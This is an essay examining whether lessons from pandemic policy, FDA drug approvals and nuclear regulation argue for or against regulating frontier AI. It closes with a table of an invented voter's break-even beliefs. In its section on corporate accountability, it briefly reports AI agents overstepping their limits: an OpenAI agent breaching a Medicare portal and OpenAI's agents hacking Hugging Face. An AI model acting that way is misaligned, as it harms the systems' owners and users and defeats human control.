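The best-known argument against AI regulation that draws on Covid-19 comes from the Brownstone Institute, which the economist Jeffrey Tucker founded in May 2021 in response to pandemic policy. InfluenceWatch describes it as a libertarian-leaning think tank, closely aligned with the Great Barrington Declaration, in which scientists argued against lockdowns. The institute holds that pandemic restrictions violated basic freedoms. In 2021, Tucker wrote that the world was "still in chains" made by governments.

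The institute published *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, an essay by Roger Bate, in January 2026. Bate had expected AI to follow the pattern of railways and electricity, which frightened people at first and then made them richer. He says the pandemic changed his mind because institutions failed, not because technology did. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. During the pandemic, governments and expert bodies took drastic measures on the basis of worst-case models, treated dissent as immoral, and rarely admitted mistakes.
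2. They did so because institutions reward confidence over humility, especially when the public is afraid, and because officials seldom give up emergency powers.
3. People now describe AI as a threat to human existence, which creates the same incentives.
4. Liability, competition and reputation restrain private companies, imperfectly but more reliably than anything restrains a government acting to prevent a catastrophe.

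Bate concludes that calls for extensive AI oversight deserve at least as much scrutiny as claims that nobody can stop the technology. Someone who wants strict rules could accept this. But he goes further at the end and suggests that the greatest risk may be the controls people accept out of fear of AI.

Bate does not deny that AI is dangerous. He points out that writers who expect catastrophe, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and more hopeful ones, such as Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom, agree that someone must restrain AI development. Only governments and international bodies have the power to do it, but he thinks their recent behaviour gives the least reason to expect them to use that power with restraint. He calls this the oversight paradox.

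The essay offers little evidence for its first two premises. It names no country, policy or date, so readers cannot check whether a measure was excessive given what officials knew at the time. The claim that officials seldom surrender emergency powers fits some cases. A health order that let American border officers turn migrants away stayed in force from March 2020 until May 2023, long after most other restrictions had ended. But lockdowns, mask rules and vaccine passes have ended almost everywhere, contrary to what the second premise suggests.

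Bate's complaint and Krakovna's are compatible, because a government that is slow to accept new evidence will both start and stop too late. Krakovna's example of travel bans against Omicron would fit Bate's essay equally well, since the bans disrupted people's lives when they could no longer do much good. Some writers on AI safety expect regulators to make both mistakes at once by writing many rules about minor harms and none that would prevent a catastrophe.

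### The invisible graveyard

The argument from medicines is stronger than Bate's because it is based on particular decisions and an explanation of why careful officials would make them. It became topical on May 6, 2026, when Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which companies would release AI models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it in the United States.

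*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, written in reply to Hassett, begins with beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA first approved one in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The article cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays. It also mentions the AIDS patients who protested outside the agency in 1988 because they could not get experimental drugs, and the delays to Covid-19 tests in early 2020.

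The article attributes the FDA's caution to fear of blame. If the agency approves a drug that kills people, everyone knows whom to blame, but if it delays a drug that would have saved people, nobody can tell which of the dead would have lived. Critics call the people who die because of such delays the "invisible graveyard." An agency that approved AI models would have the same incentive to delay, and the article argues that delay would do more harm with AI because one model has so many uses.

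Suppose a new AI system would save 1,000 lives a year by helping doctors, but has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault that would kill 5,000 people. A test would find the fault four times in five, so testing would prevent 400 deaths on average (10% × 80% × 5,000). If the test took a year, about 1,000 people would die waiting, so skipping it would be better. Testing is worthwhile only if it takes less than about five months. But an official who would be blamed for the 5,000 deaths and not for the 1,000 will want the test however long it takes.

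If the fault could kill five million people instead, the same arithmetic implies that the test would prevent 400,000 deaths on average and be worth a delay of centuries. Few medicines could kill that many people, and doctors can stop prescribing a bad one. So the history of beta blockers is good evidence about AI systems whose failures would be limited and reversible, but poor evidence about the systems that worry Krakovna. People who expect AI's benefits to be enormous can reply that delaying AI would also do much more harm than delaying any drug did.

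The article contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. The comparison is unfair because the figure for drugs starts at discovery and includes years of the company's own research. A better objection is that a general AI model, unlike a drug, has no particular use, so it is unclear what a test should measure. Supporters of approval rules have noticed this too. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, find approval regulation plausible for frontier AI in some respects but think it would fit badly if simply copied.

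### Nuclear power

The nuclear version of the argument is more popular than the evidence justifies. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* claims that the nuclear industry stalled once governments regulated it to satisfy public fears. In *AI Regulation*, the technology investor Elad Gil goes further and wrongly says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has approved no new reactor design since the 1970s. The commission certified Westinghouse's AP1000 design in 2006, and two reactors of that type now supply power in Georgia.

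Gil also contrasts the United States with France, which gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. The comparison suggests that American policy went wrong somewhere. But a state-owned company built the French reactors, so France is a poor example for the view that governments cannot manage a dangerous technology.

*The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI* gives better evidence of delay, which it blames on the National Environmental Policy Act, a law that makes federal agencies review the environmental effects of large projects. The futurist Herman Kahn complained that it was hard to find an energy project that the law had not delayed, including nuclear plants. But the law also applies to pipelines and dams, and a small fish delayed one dam. The lesson for AI is therefore about open-ended reviews and lawsuits rather than safety tests.

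Other writers blame the nuclear industry for its own decline. *Book Review*, an essay on a history of nuclear safety by Tom Wellock, the regulator's official historian, describes an industry that "tried to move fast and break things" and badly damaged itself. On this account, stricter rules at the start might have saved it. To find out how much regulation contributed to the decline, researchers would have to separate its effect from those of construction costs, accidents and cheap fossil fuels. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that AI's demand for electricity is now putting pressure on regulators to relax established reactor safety standards.

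In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace lists valuable technologies that societies have held back, including nuclear power, human cloning and much medical research. She uses these examples to support slowing AI down and to answer the claim, often made, that nobody can hold back a technology that makes money. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace does not claim that all this caution was wise.

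If regulators crippled nuclear power, then regulation can stop a profitable technology. It is hard to argue both that AI rules would do enormous damage to progress and that companies would easily get around them.

The physicist Steven Koonin answers that governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because inspectors can find enrichment plants and count uranium. A data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. Koonin therefore expects a national regulator to slow down its own companies but not the rest of the world. He may underrate how visible the largest data centres are, but AI does differ from nuclear power in this way, and Grace's list does not change that.

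### Mending the institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject the choice between restraining AI and protecting society as it is. They sort opinions by whether people take AI's power seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new capability and its effects on society. Many heads of AI companies take AI's power seriously but not the obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology. Others understand the obstacles but treat existing rules and professions as fixed, and want AI to fit around them.

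The three researchers want people to do both. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, an idea from Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). If so, there should be time to reform institutions. They want society to rely on several defences against AI's risks and consider resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected.

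Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Enthusiasts say AI will soon cure nearly every disease, while sceptics reply that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds a drug. They think the sceptics are right about trials but should also ask whether trials can become faster without becoming less safe, for instance by doing some of the testing on computers. This approach has something for both critics and defenders of the FDA, since it treats the delay as a fault to fix rather than a reason to abolish the agency.

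The history of the FDA gives the idea some support. In 1992, four years after the AIDS protest, the agency created a faster route to approval for drugs against serious diseases. In the same year, Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and reviews became much quicker. So a regulator often cited as hopeless did change after public pressure. But the change took several years, and many people died in the meantime. That would be too slow if Krakovna is right about AI.

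Krakovna had already said that a good outcome depended on more competent institutions, so she differs from Kapoor and colleagues mainly over how likely reform is. One reader of her post thought reform very unlikely, because people have known about political dysfunction for decades and would have used any easy remedy by now. Krakovna suggested that powerful AI might help institutions improve, though she was unsure how well this would work.

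Reform can also do harm. The consultant Mark Neely, who broadly agrees with Kapoor and colleagues, concedes that organisations in a hurry often remove controls they later wish they had kept. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, replies that doing nothing is not neutral, because people adopt AI anyway and use it according to old habits. That is true, but it does not help a reformer decide which controls to keep. Someone trying to speed up drug trials in the 1950s, for example, might well have removed the most important controls.

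### Choosing the cases

All these writers chose their cases knowing how each had ended, and most of the cases also support the other side. The table gives examples.

| Case | Evidence of too little caution | Evidence of too much |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Western governments wasted a month of warning | Britain and Canada banned travel when Omicron was already spreading at home |
| Medicines | Many countries let companies sell thalidomide in the late 1950s | The FDA approved beta blockers years after Europe |
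| Nuclear power | The industry built plants before it understood the risks | Environmental reviews delayed new plants |

Critics of the FDA tend to leave out thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA had refused to approve it because a reviewer wanted more evidence of its safety. If the agency had approved drugs as quickly as its critics wanted, many more American babies would have been harmed.

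The US shortage of Covid-19 tests in February and March 2020 can support both arguments. Krakovna would call it a failure to prepare, while *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* blames the FDA's procedures. Both may be right, since a government can neglect to build its own capacity and also obstruct everyone else's.

A fairer method would be to list every technology that met some condition, such as having drawn a serious public warning before widespread use, and then count how often governments acted too late, too harshly or about right. Researchers would have to define "too harshly" before looking at the results. Even then, the list might contain nothing much like frontier AI.

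The list would also have to include successes, and the Covid-19 vaccine is the most awkward one for everybody. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments had ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Governments were evidently able to act quickly and take risks.

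Writers disagree about whether even the vaccines were a success. Grace notes that many people died while the vaccines went through trials, which suggests that the authorities were still too slow. Bate says that fear was used to justify emergency authorisations, among other things. Krakovna's argument is compatible with the vaccines being a success, because they came after governments had agreed that there was an emergency. She worries that with AI this agreement may come too late for any remedy.

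### Who would be in charge?

Health ministries and the FDA handled most of the pandemic decisions, while the main bills in Congress would put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. One agency's record is weak evidence about another unless they fail for the same reasons. The argument about blame is therefore more useful than Bate's general account of institutions. By that argument, any agency will be too cautious if people blame it for accidents but not for delays, and an AI agency might well be in that position.

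The Commerce Department's block on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a small test of acting without waiting for agreement. The department lifted the block within three weeks. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls the process arbitrary because no public standard defines what makes a model dangerous or what the government may do about it. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval but concedes that the FDA at least has an established process. A regulator with fixed rules might be slower than an official with broad discretion, but companies would know what to expect.

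Bate's fourth premise, that companies are under better control than governments, is the weakest part of his essay. Liability works poorly for very large disasters. A company worth $100 billion cannot pay more than that in damages, so if its product could do $1 trillion of harm, its owners have a financial reason to worry about only a tenth of it. Reputation restrains a company only if people find out what it did, and Australians did not hear about the OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal for months. Competition can make things worse, and Bate explains that Yudkowsky and Soares fear AI because competition ensures that someone will cut corners.

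AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* makes a better case for leaving the work to industry. It argues that engineers who use AI see what goes wrong, and that their standards can change faster than a law. Many good technical standards have come about this way. The approach works best when mistakes are frequent and small enough to learn from, and it leaves open who will make a company follow a standard that costs it money. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that AI companies decide for themselves whether their systems are safe, while drug makers have to run trials under the FDA's framework.

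The events of 2026 did not help the companies' case. Sinha (2026) writes in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that by September safety had taken over public debate about AI, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha thinks such warnings mislead people as much as the industry's hype does. Still, a resignation in protest is at least some evidence that a company's internal checks did not satisfy people who knew them well.

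Critics of regulation are right that companies' flaws don't show that governments would do better. But both should be judged by the same standard, and Bate asks much harder questions about governments than about companies.

### Where people who fear AI disagree

People can agree about the dangers of AI and still want very different policies. Koonin notes that his paper and two others, written independently at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, all describe the problem as grave and urgent. The historian Niall Ferguson wants arms control between the United States and China. Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and their colleagues want a coalition of governments and companies to build defences. Koonin expects governments to break any treaty that becomes burdensome, and would settle for more transparency at home.

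The calculation for Carl, the invented neighbour, shows how much his support for a rule depends on his beliefs about government rather than about AI. In every row of the table, he expects $100 of harm from AI companies without a rule, but how likely the rule must be to work before he supports it changes from row to row.

| What Carl believes about the rule | Chance of success he needs |
|---|---|
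| Starting point | 30% |
| It will come late, so it prevents only 20% of the harm even if it works | 75% |
| Officials will never give up the new powers, so a botched rule costs him $200 | 75% |
| It will delay useful products, so any rule costs him $40 | 60% |

The second row resembles Krakovna's worry, the third Bate's, and the last the argument from medicines. In all three, Carl becomes much more sceptical of the rule, although he is just as afraid of AI as before. Kapoor and colleagues would tell him to improve the agency, which raises the chance of success.

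Krakovna's worry and Bate's require the same 75%, but they call for opposite remedies. If the danger is that governments act too late, they should act before everyone agrees and accept that they will sometimes overreact, as Krakovna says about the pandemic. This makes sense only if they can undo an overreaction later. Bate thinks they usually cannot, so in his view the mistakes of acting early tend to last.

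They therefore disagree about whether a government can reverse a bad rule, and the record is mixed. The United States still has its environmental review law after half a century of complaints. The FDA became faster, but only after years of pressure. Most pandemic restrictions ended within about three years, and the block on Anthropic's models ended within three weeks. Emergency orders seem to be easier to reverse than laws and agencies. This gives Bate's view some support, but a licensing system for frontier AI would need both a law and an agency.

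A law could deal with part of the disagreement by starting soon and expiring after a few years unless Congress renewed it. This would give people who share Bate's fears less reason to oppose the law, because keeping the powers it grants would take a new vote. Those who share Krakovna's fears would get earlier action, but would have to accept the risk that Congress lets the law lapse just before the most dangerous systems arrive.
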